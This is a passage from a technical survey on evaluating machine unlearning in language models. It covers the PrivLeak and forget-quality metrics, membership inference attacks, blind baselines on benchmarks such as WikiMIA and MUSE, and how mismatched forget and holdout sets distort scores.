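Suppose the five wrong answers have an average length-adjusted probability of 0.10. If the original model gives the paraphrased right answer 0.40, the truth ratio is 0.25. If the unlearned model gives it only 0.12, the ratio is 0.83, because the right answer is now only slightly more probable than the average wrong one. Dorna and colleagues instead divide the right answer's probability by the sum of that probability and the wrong answers' average. Their version gives the same two models scores of 0.80 and 0.55, and a *higher* score means more knowledge.

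A single truth ratio has no correct value, because even a model that has never seen an author may guess some facts from a name or birthplace. The evaluator therefore uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare all the unlearned model's truth ratios with all the retrained model's. For each possible value, the test compares the share of each model's ratios at or below it. If 60% of the unlearned model's ratios are at or below 0.8 and only 45% of the retrained model's are, the gap at 0.8 is 0.15. The test statistic is the largest such gap. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution, and a high value counts as success.

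The same gap gives very different p-values depending on the number of questions. With n questions per model, the test rejects at the 5% level when the gap exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). The usual large-sample formula gives these figures:

| Questions | Smallest gap rejected at 5% | Forget quality for a gap of 0.10 | Forget quality for a gap of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
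| 400 | 0.096 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |

An unlearned model that differs from the retrained one by 0.15 passes the test easily with 40 questions but fails badly with 400. The smaller forget set makes the test easier to pass even if the unlearning is no better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the two-author set and describes it as close to the upper bound of 1. A model with a gap of 0.10 would get that score with 40 questions but fail on the 20-author set.

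At the other extreme, tiny p-values exaggerate the differences between methods. On the 20-author set, Di Gennaro and colleagues found an average forget quality of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ for their own method and 5 × 10⁻²⁴ for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. These correspond to gaps of roughly 0.20 and 0.37. Both methods fail clearly, but SimNPO's gap is less than twice as large, even though the p-values differ by nearly 17 orders of magnitude. Reporting the gap and the number of questions beside the p-value would prevent both misreadings.

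The p-value is also only approximate, because the test assumes independent observations, while both models answer the same questions and there are 20 questions per author. A high p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference with this many questions, so the two models may still behave differently.

### Attack accuracy

Much of the wider unlearning literature reports attack accuracy, the share of records that a membership inference attack labels correctly. Some researchers aim for 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. Others aim for the accuracy the same attack has on the retrained model. They count the forget records as "members" there too, although that model was not trained on them.

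An unlearned model can meet one target and miss the other. With a loss threshold of 0.5, the attack on the clinic's unlearned model wrongly labels all three forget patients non-members and D a member. It is right only about E and F, so its accuracy is 33%. It makes the same four mistakes on the retrained model, so the unlearned model matches the retrained model exactly but misses the 50% target by 17 points. If the threshold rises to 0.65, the attack on the unlearned model correctly labels patient A a member, because A's loss on that model is 0.6. Accuracy rises to 50% on the unlearned model but stays at 33% on the retrained model, so the unlearned model now meets the 50% target but no longer matches the retrained model.

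The 50% accuracy target needs equal numbers of forget and holdout records. With 100 forget records and 900 holdout records, an attack that always predicts "non-member" is 90% accurate. Both this target and the AUC target of 0.5 need the two sets to come from the same distribution. *Less is More* (2026) uses both kinds of comparison. It always runs attacks on forget and holdout examples, and adds PrivLeak when a retrained model is available.

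As with the AUC, an attacker can reverse the guesses if accuracy falls well below 50%, so a paper that marks attack accuracy as "lower is better" rewards over-unlearning.

### How much of a score is chance

An AUC calculated from a limited number of passages would come out differently with other passages from the same source. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) puts a 95% interval around each AUC, using an approximation by Hanley and McNeil. For an AUC of 0.5 with n records in each set, their formula for the standard error reduces to

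√((2n + 1) / (12n²)).

With the clinic's 100 records in each set, the standard error of the AUC is 0.041, so about 95% of samples would give an AUC within 0.08 of the true value. The ±5% band on News allows only 0.0235 on either side of 0.47. Even if the retrained model's AUC were known exactly, a perfectly unlearned model tested on 100 passages per set would land inside the band only about 43% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require nearly 1,200 passages per set.

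In practice, both AUCs come from the same passages, so some of the error cancels. How much cancels depends on how similarly the two models rank the passages. If the correlation between the errors in the two AUCs is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.041. If it is 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.018, but the 95% range of ±0.036 is still wider than the band. An evaluator can measure the uncertainty in PrivLeak directly by *bootstrapping*, which involves drawing passages at random with replacement, recalculating PrivLeak from both models on the same draw, repeating this several thousand times and reporting the range that contains 95% of the results.

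Lee and colleagues did this for their other scores, with 9,999 draws each, but not for PrivLeak. For example, the retrained model's score for knowledge of the forget articles was 33.1, with an interval from 26.8 to 39.5. They give the sizes of their sets in tokens and do not state how many passages they used for PrivLeak. The forget set in the main News experiments had 0.8 million tokens, which would make about 390 passages of 2,048 tokens, the length they used when generating questions. With the same number of holdout passages, the standard error of one AUC would be about 0.02, so its 95% range would again be wider than the band.

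Sampling error matters for scores close to the pass mark, but it is far too small to cast doubt on scores near −100% or +100%. On News, *GROM* (2026) reports −3.8% for its method, which passes, and *Nullify* reports −5.2% for its own, which narrowly fails. The retrained AUC is about 0.47, so the two scores differ by less than 0.01 in AUC, which is too little to rank the methods.

Repeating the unlearning with different random seeds measures how stable the unlearning method is. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) does this, typically with five or more runs, and reports the mean and standard deviation of PrivLeak. But if every run is scored on the same passages, an unrepresentative set of passages shifts all the results together, and the spread between seeds does not reflect that shift.

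### Tuning without the privacy scores

When Dorna and colleagues tuned their eight methods without privacy scores, they chose each method's settings by the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a usefulness score. Researchers normally avoid tuning on test data, but Dorna and colleagues argue that checking against the forget set is legitimate because a developer knows exactly which data to erase.

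The privacy score added afterwards combines four membership inference attacks and measures how close each attack's result on the unlearned model is to its result on the retrained model. The table gives the full results with and without this score.

| Method | What it does to the forget set | Privacy | Overall, with privacy | Overall, without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | Lowers its probability, without reference to the original model | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
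| RMU | Disrupts the model's internal representations of it | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | Trains on the model's own outputs, with less confidence in the forget text | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | Trains on plausible alternative answers | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | Trains on "I don't know" answers | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | Lowers its probability relative to the original model | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
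| IdkDPO | Trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | Raises the model's errors on it | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

The four methods that rank highest when privacy is left out are AltPO, NPO, IdkDPO and GradDiff. All four have lower privacy scores than the original model, which scored 0.10 before any unlearning. The forgetting score helps to explain this, because it rewards a model for knowing as little as possible about the forget set. The retrained model scores only 0.31 on it, since it can still get parts of some answers right, while GradDiff scores 0.97. Tuning for forgetting therefore encourages developers to produce a model that knows much less about the forget set than a retrained model would, and the attacks detect the difference.

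However, the ranking that includes privacy compares methods whose settings were chosen without considering it. GradDiff might have done better with settings chosen to keep it close to the retrained model. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that how they select settings can change the ranking substantially.

### What papers use now, and what each score needs

PrivLeak remains common in 2026. *GROM*, *Nullify*, *Forgetting Only What Matters*, *KUDA* (2026) and *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) all use it on MUSE. *Nullify* also reports forget quality on TOFU. Di Gennaro and colleagues report both scores but treat them as diagnostics rather than main results, partly because a score can be hard to interpret when a model has collapsed. They warn against assuming that current approximate methods guarantee any privacy.

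Other work does not use a retrained model. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) uses a language model to propose and refine unlearning methods, and selects among them by forgetting and usefulness alone, so the selection does not penalize overshooting. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) calculates Min-K%++ on the forget set, using the lowest-scoring 40% of tokens, and counts a lower value as better unlearning. This requires neither a holdout set nor a retrained model, but without one of them there is no target value to show when unlearning should stop.

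| Score | Counts as success | Data or model needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC against chance | 0.5 | Holdout set | Forget and holdout records are i.i.d. |
| Attack accuracy against chance | 50% | Holdout set of equal size | Forget and holdout records are i.i.d. |
| Attack accuracy against retraining | Same accuracy on both models | Holdout set and retrained model | The retrained model is typical of what retraining would produce |
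| PrivLeak | Between −5% and +5% | Holdout set and retrained model | The retrained model is typical, and there are enough passages to measure a 5% gap |
| Forget quality | High p-value | Retrained model, paraphrased answers and wrong answers | The retrained model is typical, and there are enough questions to reveal a difference that matters |
| Min-K%++ on the forget set alone | Lower value | Forget set only | Lower is always better, which is false once the model over-unlearns |

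## Choosing held-out data and checking that it matches the deleted data

Four of the six standard scores need a holdout set, and the two whose target is chance-level guessing also need it to match the forget set. Benchmark designers can get a matching set by splitting their data at random before training. An evaluator who receives a finished model and a list of deletion requests has to find holdout records afterwards, and many researchers who tried this for language models ended up with two sets that differed in obvious ways.

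### Where held-out data can come from

The best holdout records are those set aside at random before training. The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, has a test split of this kind, so researchers often run membership inference attacks on Pythia, a family of models trained on the rest of the Pile. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) also recommends DataComp and DataComp-LM, two benchmarks whose designers drew training pools at random from a much larger collection. Most models in these benchmarks trained only on documents that passed a filter, so an evaluator has to put the holdout documents through the same filter.

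An evaluator can still get a random test split for a model that has none if the developer has released the order of the training data and copies of the model saved during training. Developers usually shuffle the data before training, and some release both. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, took a copy of Pythia saved at step 97,000 and treated the text used before that step as members and the text used after it as non-members. Because the data was shuffled, the two groups are random samples of the same data. However, the finished model has trained on both groups, so an evaluator would have to apply the unlearning method to the saved copy instead.

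Without a random split, the evaluator has to find held-out data that resembles what one would have produced. Common substitutes are leftover documents from the same source, documents that appeared just after the developer stopped collecting data, and an author's unpublished drafts. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses generated text as the held-out data and adjusts for its remaining differences from the real text.

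### How the two sets come to differ

Das and colleagues attribute the mismatches to cut-off dates, imperfect attempts to repeat how the training data was collected, and outliers that are easy to tell apart even when typical records are not.

In WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, the members and non-members come from different periods. The members are passages from Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the non-members come from pages from after the start of 2023. A model released between those dates could have trained only on the older pages, so the membership labels are probably right. But the passages often mention dates, so Das and colleagues could separate the two groups without using a model. Their rule labels a passage a member if the latest date in it is before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, the rule identified 52.3% of the members, while the best published attack,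 which had access to a model, identified 43.2%.

Shortening the time gap helps, but even a month can matter. One dataset compares scientific papers posted on the arXiv website in February 2023 with papers from March 2023. GPT-4 came out on 14 March, and a large computer vision conference had its deadline on 8 March. The terms "GPT-4" and "iccvfinalcopy" (a label from that conference's template) were about 25 times as likely to appear in the March papers.

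Held-out data can differ from the members even when both are collected by the same procedure, as happened with a dataset of books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The members were books that the library had added before February 2019, and the non-members were later additions. To avoid a difference in age, the dataset's designers kept only books first published between 1850 and 1910 in both groups. But the library had changed the standard text at the front of its files, including the ending of a web link from ".htm" to ".html". A blind baseline, meaning a classifier that doesn't use the model, identified 55.1% of members from such details, with a false positive rate of 1%.

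Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), some of whom had built the Gutenberg dataset, report in *SoK* that removing the first and last tenth of each book lowered the AUC of their blind classifier only from 0.997 to 0.889. The books added later had less old-fashioned typography and fewer racial slurs, perhaps because different people had chosen or prepared them.

Rare features still distinguished members from non-members in LAION-MI, a dataset of captioned images whose designers had worked hard to match the two groups. They took non-members from a multilingual collection, translated the captions into English, and kept a subset that a classifier could not easily distinguish from the members. Das and colleagues then searched for rare characters and found a non-breaking space in 0.30% of the members' captions and none of the non-members', because the translation software could not produce one. By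 combining many such clues, they identified 8.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best published attack.

An average measure such as AUC can easily miss a difference between the forget set and the holdout set that affects only a few records. Suppose that 3% of forget records contain a marker that no holdout record has, and the sets are otherwise identical. A classifier that detects the marker ranks those records above every holdout record and ranks the rest at random, so its AUC is 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.5, or 0.515. That is close to the 0.5 expected by chance, yet the classifier identifies 3% of the forget set with no false positives.

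### Blind baselines against published attacks

Das and colleagues built blind baselines for eight datasets that other researchers had used to evaluate attacks. Some baselines used dates, some used word counts, and some used short sequences of words or characters that were much more common among members. The team chose the words or sequences using 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

| Dataset | Members and non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
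|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia events before 2017, after 2023 | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Well-known older books, books from 2023 on | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Articles from before March 2020, after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Papers from before July 2020, from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | All papers before March 2023, papers from that month | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
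| arXiv, month against month | Papers from February 2023, from March 2023 | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Original captions, translated captions | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Books added before February 2019, after | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

In three rows the two results are almost equal, so the blind baseline isn't clearly better there. Many of the blind baselines also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of both groups, which attacks such as Min-K% Prob do not need. An attack may therefore have learned something from the model even where the blind score is higher, but its score on that dataset is no evidence that it did.

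Meeus and colleagues reached the same conclusion independently in the same week. They trained a random forest (a vote among many small decision trees) on the counts of common words, and tested it on six datasets that researchers had assembled after a model's release. The AUC was 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.94 on BookMIA. It was lower, but still above chance, on three collections of scientific papers, abstracts and online questions (0.69, 0.60 and 0.61). The most useful words for WikiMIA were years. For BookMIA they included "didn" and "wasn", because the older and newer books formatted contractions differently.

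In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) give the most direct evidence that attacks on WikiMIA detect when a text was written. They replaced WikiMIA's members with Wikipedia passages from the Pile's held-out data, which Pythia had never trained on, and left the newer non-members in place. Neither group now contained any members, so an attack that detected membership should have had an AUC of 0.5. Min-K% Prob scored about 0.7, roughly the same as on the original WikiMIA. When they compared Wikipedia passages from the Pile's training and held-out data, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

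### What attacks achieve on matched data

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, taking members and non-members from the Pile's random split. Every AUC was below 0.6 except on code from GitHub. The best attack on the largest model subtracts a second language model's loss to adjust for how difficult a text is. It scored 0.58 on Wikipedia passages from the random split, and 0.80 when the non-members were Wikipedia articles from after August 2023.

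Later work suggests that this result holds for ordinary web text but not for all training data. Wang and colleagues tested six attacks on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found no AUC significantly above 0.5. They note that a stronger attack has since succeeded on this kind of data, but it requires training many extra models.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters and fully public training data. They matched members and non-members by quality, date and vocabulary wherever they could. If the developers had kept only documents above a quality cutoff, for example, Shi and colleagues took members from just above the cutoff and non-members from just below it. They then searched for the set of members whose word frequencies best matched those of the non-members. A blind classifier scored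 between 0.48 and 0.52 on each of the nine kinds of data.

The best attack averaged an AUC of 0.68 on this matched data, but results varied widely. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an attack that divides the model's loss by the compressed size of the text scored 0.99 against the largest model. On general web pages and web pages about mathematics, the attacks with the best overall results averaged about 0.6. An evaluator therefore cannot assume either that membership is detectable in a large model or that it is undetectable. Where the true signal is weak, a small mismatch between the two sets can easily outweigh it.

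Shi and colleagues also made a second version of the benchmark with the same non-members but randomly chosen members, so the groups no longer matched. Some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. On the mathematical web pages, the AUC rose by 0.29 for an attack based on the plain loss and fell by 0.31 for the attack based on compressed size. A mismatch can therefore hide signs of training as well as create false ones.

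Researchers have also tried to fix WikiMIA. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, so that both groups cover the same topics. The paper's attack gives a model the first half of a passage and measures how much of the second half it reproduces. Against GPT-4, the attack's AUC was 0.84 on an updated WikiMIA that kept the old design and 0.57 on the new dataset. Against LLaMA-65B, it was 0.64 on both, so the old design did not inflate every result equally.

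Even this repair may be incomplete. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports that, in model-free checks of several recent benchmarks, including the work of Hallinan and colleagues, only LAION-MI was mostly unaffected by distribution shift. This can be consistent with Das and colleagues' findings on LAION-MI, because they exploited rare characters in the captions, while *FiMMIA*'s image checks use visual features.

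### When a non-member is almost a member

Text complicates matching further, because a passage the model never trained on may consist largely of phrases it did train on. Duan and colleagues measured this as *n-gram overlap*, the share of a text's n-word sequences that appear in the training data. A 100-word passage contains 94 sequences of seven words, so if 47 of them appear in the training data, the overlap is 50%. In the Pile's random test split, the average seven-word overlap was 41.0% for medical papers and 76.9% for GitHub code.

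Removing non-members that overlap heavily with the training data can make the remaining ones unrepresentative. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, the best attack AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.79 on the medical papers and from 0.69 to 0.91 on the code. They warned that this filter selects the texts least like the training data. Meeus and colleagues confirmed this with their blind classifier, which scored about 0.5 on the Pile's random split but 0.78 on the filtered medical papers and 0.86 on the filtered code. Much of the attacks' improvement could therefore come from the filter. With a gentler filter, which removed only texts with more than 80% overlap in 13-word sequences, the classifier scored close to 0.5 on almost everything, though it still scored 0.68 on the code.

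Wang and colleagues explain how filtering only one side biases the comparison. If two copies of a rare document land in the training data, the developer removes one, but if both land in the test data, which the developer compares only with the training data, both survive. Rare documents with copies are then more common among the non-members. Removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it would solve this, but an evaluator who arrives after training cannot do that. The same problem may affect *OLMo-Detect*, where Shi and colleagues removed overlapping texts only from the non-members. Their matched vocabulary and blind check make a large bias less likely, but word counts might not reveal this kind.

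Overlap also makes it unclear what an evaluator should count as a member. Duan and colleagues replaced one token in each of many training passages with a random token. At a threshold that flagged 10% of genuine non-members as members, their attacks flagged fewer than 1% of the altered passages. But someone who wanted their address removed from a model probably wouldn't consider a copy with one word changed to be a different record.

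### The check, step by step

An evaluator can combine these lessons into a check that takes little computing power, at least until the last step.

1. Process both sets in the same way. Remove headers and standard templates, cut passages to the same length, and apply any filter that the developer used on the training data.
2. Remove near-duplicates by one rule for both sets. Compare every forget and holdout record with the retain set and with the opposite set, and drop those above a chosen overlap, whichever set they are in. List the forget records that this removes, because the test will no longer cover them.
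3. Train several classifiers to tell forget records from holdout records without using the model. Divide the records into ten parts, train on nine, score the tenth, and rotate until every record has a score. Keep all records from one author or patient in the same part.
4. Calculate the AUC of those scores and a 95% interval around it.
5. Inspect the tails. Report how many forget records the classifier identifies at a false positive rate of 1%, and read the words or features that it relied on most.
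6. Compare the two sets' overlap with the retain set. If the holdout records have much less in common with it, they are probably unrepresentative.
7. If possible, run the membership inference attack itself on a similar model that trained on neither set.

Keeping each author's passages together in the third step can change the result considerably. Das and colleagues' classifier scored 0.914 on BookMIA when passages by the same author could appear in both its training and test data, and 0.803 when they could not. The higher score comes partly from character names, which identify particular books, while the lower score reflects differences that carry over to authors outside its training data.

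The confidence interval for the AUC matters because a small sample can make two different sets look alike. Wang and colleagues tested their classifiers on 1,000 records of each kind, which gave a 95% interval of about ±0.025, compared with ±0.08 for 100 records. Four ways of representing the text, from word counts to the output of a small language model, gave AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. The evaluator should check the upper end of the interval, because an interval that includes 0.5 may also include AUCs that indicate a serious mismatch. When each person contributes several records, the evaluator should compute the interval by resampling people instead of records, or it will be too narrow.

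Measuring an attack's performance at low false positive rates requires even more data. With 100 held-out records, a false positive rate of 1% is one record, so a single odd passage can change the result.

*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on models for data in tables, describes the seventh step, which is to replace the target model with one trained on entirely different data and keep everything else the same. Any success the attack has against this substitute must come from differences in the data, so only the additional success on the target model counts as evidence of training. The clinic could borrow another hospital's readmission model and run its attack on the same forget and holdout patients. If the AUC were 0.60 there too, an AUC of 0.60 on the clinic's own model might not reflect any memory of the forget patients.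 This check detects differences that affect the attack, whereas a text classifier may pick up differences, such as a link ending, that hardly change the model's loss.

If the classifier can tell the deleted and held-out sets apart, the words most useful to it often show why, and the evaluator can remove the cause and try again. But repeated repairs tend to produce sets that this particular classifier can't separate and another might. LAION-MI used captions selected to be hard for one classifier to separate, and Das and colleagues separated them with a different method. The final check should therefore use a classifier that wasn't used in the repairs.

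### Why passing the check does not prove a match

If a blind classifier can't tell two sets apart, they may still differ in ways that another classifier would detect, just as a failed attack doesn't rule out a successful one. For this reason, Meeus and colleagues call the AUC of their word-count classifier a lower bound. The classifier ignores word order, so it would score 0.5 on a set of fluent texts and a set of the same texts with their words shuffled, even though a language model would give the shuffled texts a much higher loss.

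Meeus and colleagues' classifier scored 0.534 on the papers from February and March 2023, with a standard deviation of 0.027 over repeated runs, which is compatible with chance. But Das and colleagues, who rebuilt a similar dataset, found that words such as "pre-registered" and "MMoE" identified 2.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%. This effect is small, but as large as the best attack's.

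The deleted and held-out sets can also differ in how they relate to the retain set, and comparing them only with each other will not reveal this. Suppose that many of the clinic's withdrawn patients have siblings whose records remain, while the new patients have none. The two groups could have identical ages, diagnoses and treatments, so that no blind classifier could tell them apart. The model might still predict the withdrawn patients better, because it had learned from their siblings. For text, comparing each set's overlap with the retain set may reveal this kind of difference, but the clinic would need to know which patients are related.

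### Why real deletion requests are hard to match

Unlearning benchmarks such as MUSE and TOFU largely avoid the difficulties of matching held-out data to deleted data, because their designers controlled where both came from. Real deletion requests, however, usually arrive in groups, each about one person, author or topic.

Suppose a novelist asks a developer to remove all her books. All her published work is then in the forget set, leaving none for the holdout set. If the evaluator uses other people's novels instead, a classifier can separate the sets by style and character names. If the evaluator waits for her next novel, the sets differ in date, and perhaps in subject. Matching is even harder when the request is to remove everything about one topic, because unseen text about anything else differs from the forget set by definition.

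Maini and colleagues suggest using an author's unpublished drafts, which the developer cannot have collected. Their method tests whether a model was trained on a whole set of texts, and it assumes that the published and unpublished texts come from the same distribution. This is plausible if a publisher picked one of several equally finished versions, but doubtful if the author rejected the other drafts because they were worse or an editor polished only the published one. Drafts of the same chapter may also share so many sentences with the published text that they are near-duplicates.

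Grouping also reduces the amount of evidence, because posts by one person share a vocabulary, interests and probably a period. Two hundred of them provide much less information than single posts by 200 people. If the forget set contains only one person's records, an evaluator can't keep them together during cross-validation, because holding them out leaves no forget records for training the classifier.

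Even when many unrelated people ask for deletion, they are a self-selected group. Patients who have a stigmatized illness, have read about a data breach, or have moved away may be more likely to withdraw from a clinic's dataset. The clinic can correct for characteristics it has recorded, but it probably doesn't know why each person withdrew.

Correcting for recorded characteristics also leaves less data to test with. Suppose again that 80 of the 100 withdrawn patients are under 40, compared with 20 of the 100 new ones. To match the withdrawn patients' age split, the clinic could keep all 20 younger new patients and choose five of the older ones at random, but that leaves only 25 holdout patients. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, the 95% range for an AUC near 0.5 then widens from about ±0.08 to about ±0.13.

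An alternative is to keep all the holdout records and estimate how the attack's scores would look on a matched set. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) does this by learning how scores depend on the features of known non-members. The method requires that the available non-members cover the same range of features as the members, and that non-members with the same features have the same distribution of scores whether they come from the holdout's population or the members'. If none of the clinic's new patients were under 40, the clinic would have to extrapolate from older people to guess how a 30-year-old the model hadn't seen would score. If the patients who withdrew had an unrecorded illness that made their outcomes harder to predict, the estimate could be wrong even with plenty of new patients of every age.

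## What a mismatched comparison does to a score, and how to design a sound one

An evaluator may have to run the test even when the forget and holdout sets can't be matched perfectly. The size and direction of the mismatch determine how misleading the result will be, and the evaluator can use simple arithmetic to work out when the mismatch matters.

### How a mismatch hides memory or imitates it

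Suppose that an attack gives each record a score that is higher the worse the model fits the record, as in MUSE. Suppose too that the scores in each set follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and let d be the forget set's mean score minus the holdout set's. Two things determine d. The *shift* is the difference that would exist even in a model that had never trained on the forget set, because one set is simply harder to predict. The *memory* is the amount by which leftover training lowers the forget set's scores. So

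d = shift − memory.

Now take one forget record and one holdout record at random. The difference between their scores is also normal, with a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the forget record has the higher score is therefore

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

If the clinic's withdrawn patients had unusually complicated histories, the shift might be +0.5. If the unlearning method also left a memory of 0.5, the two would cancel and the AUC would be 0.5. An evaluator who compares the AUC with chance would pass the model despite its remaining memory of the patients. The retrained model has the shift but no memory, so its AUC would be 0.64, and the same evaluator would wrongly conclude that it fits the patients abnormally badly.

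A shift of −0.5, which would arise if the withdrawn patients were easier to predict than the new ones, causes the opposite error. The retrained model's AUC is then 0.36, which looks like memorization. A developer who keeps unlearning until the AUC reaches 0.5 will push the forget set's scores half a standard deviation above the level retraining would have produced.

Shifts of this size are realistic. Min-K% Prob had an AUC of about 0.7 on the version of WikiMIA that contained no members, which by the formula corresponds to a shift of about 0.74 in one direction or the other.

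### What a retrained model corrects

PrivLeak accounts for shift by measuring the unlearned model's AUC relative to the retrained model's. In the false pass above, the unlearned model's AUC is 0.50 and the retrained model's is 0.64, so PrivLeak is about −22%, which is correctly a clear failure.

The correction is less dependable when little memory remains. In the table, the unlearned model always has a memory of 0.1. The last column gives the largest memory that would still pass MUSE's ±5% band.

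| Shift | AUC, retrained model | AUC, unlearned model | Gap | PrivLeak | Largest memory that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.362 | 0.336 | −0.026 | −7.2% | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.472 | −0.028 | −5.6% | 0.09 |
| +0.5 | 0.638 | 0.611 | −0.027 | −4.2% | 0.12 |
| +2 | 0.921 | 0.910 | −0.011 | −1.2% | 0.37 |

A model with the same leftover memory fails when there is no shift and passes when the shift is +0.5. In the first three rows, the gap between the AUCs barely changes, so PrivLeak differs almost entirely because the gap is divided by a larger or smaller number. With a shift of +2, the gap shrinks because nearly every forget record already scores higher than nearly every holdout record, and a little memory changes the order of few pairs. A model could then keep about four times as much memory as it could without a shift and still pass.

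An evaluator can undo this distortion by inverting the formula to convert each AUC back to a value of d. In the +0.5 row, the retrained model's AUC gives d = 0.5 and the unlearned model's gives d = 0.4, so the difference recovers the memory of 0.1. Every other row gives the same difference. However, real scores will fit the formula only roughly, and an AUC very close to 0 or 1 gives an unstable value of d because so few pairs determine it.

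All these corrections also assume that the shift is the same in both models, which is false if the unlearning method has badly damaged one of them. Suppose the shift is +0.5 and the unlearned model now fits all text so badly that its AUC is 0.5. PrivLeak is again −22%, the same score as for a working model that retains much of the data, even though the damaged model may retain none of it.

### The Books half of MUSE

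Something like this may have happened on Books. For the News half of MUSE, Lee and colleagues divided the articles at random, which gives the forget and holdout sets the same mix of dates. The retrained model's AUC of 0.47 also shows no sign of a large shift. *GUARD* (2025), a paper on an unlearning method that works during text generation, still repeats earlier advice to be cautious about PrivLeak on News because the articles depend on time.

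The Books comparison is less certain to be sound. The forget set contains 1.1 million tokens of the Harry Potter novels and the holdout set another 0.6 million, but Lee and colleagues don't describe a random split between the two. If they split the novels by volume, the sets will differ in characters and plot, and perhaps in style. They acknowledge in a footnote that differences between forget and holdout sets sometimes move the retrained model's AUC away from 0.5, but they report that AUC only for News.

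The published scores limit what the Books value can be. Since PrivLeak is a relative gap, we can calculate the AUC behind each score if we assume a value for the retrained model's AUC. The last two columns below assume 0.50 and 0.64.

| Model | PrivLeak | Retained knowledge | AUC if retrained is 0.50 | AUC if retrained is 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −57.5% | 66.9 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Gradient ascent | −25.0% | 0.0 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
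| NPO | −24.3% | 0.0 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| GradDiff | −26.5% | 10.7 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Who's Harry Potter | +56.5% | 63.6 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

After gradient ascent, the model could no longer reproduce any of the novels or answer questions about them or about the retained text, which came from a fan encyclopedia. Yet its PrivLeak of −25% counts as under-unlearning, the label for a model that still remembers too much.

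If the ruined model's AUC were exactly 0.5, the retrained model's would be 0.5/0.75, or 0.67. That is impossible, because the AUC for Who's Harry Potter would then be 1.565 × 0.67, which is more than 1. To keep that AUC from exceeding 1, the retrained model's can be at most 0.64, and the ruined model's at most 0.48. A retrained AUC slightly below 0.64 would fit the other evidence fairly well. It would put gradient ascent and NPO close to chance and Who's Harry Potter close to 1, about where that method was on News. In the formula, this would be a shift of nearly +0.5.

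This is an inference from published scores, and it assumes that ruined models have AUCs near 0.5, which isn't always true. On News, NPO also left the model unable to answer any questions about the retained articles, but its AUC was 0.58. The shift may also depend on the attack. The code that Lee and colleagues released defaults to Min-K% Prob with K set to 40, but users can choose other values of K or a plain measure of how well the model predicts the text. Two sets of passages could differ on one of these statistics but not on another.

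The original model's score is odd as well. The model could reproduce the forget passages almost word for word, so its AUC should be close to 0 and its PrivLeak close to −100%, as on News. A score of −57.5% means that in at least a fifth of the pairs of forget and holdout passages, the model fitted the holdout passage better than the one it had memorised. A shift in the difficulty of the text could hardly explain that by itself. The model might also have memorised some of the holdout text, although Lee and colleagues chose a starting model whose training data did not include the novels.

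Researchers still use the Books half of MUSE. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) reports leakage on both halves, and *GROM* also ran its method on both. A reader who sees a score of about −25% on Books should check the retained knowledge before concluding that the model has memorized the novels.

### Assigning records at random before training

The surest way to avoid a shift is to choose the training records at random. Suppose the clinic had started with 12,500 eligible patients, randomly left out 2,500, and trained on the other 10,000. Any differences between the two groups would then be due to chance, whether in age, diagnosis, or characteristics that nobody had recorded.

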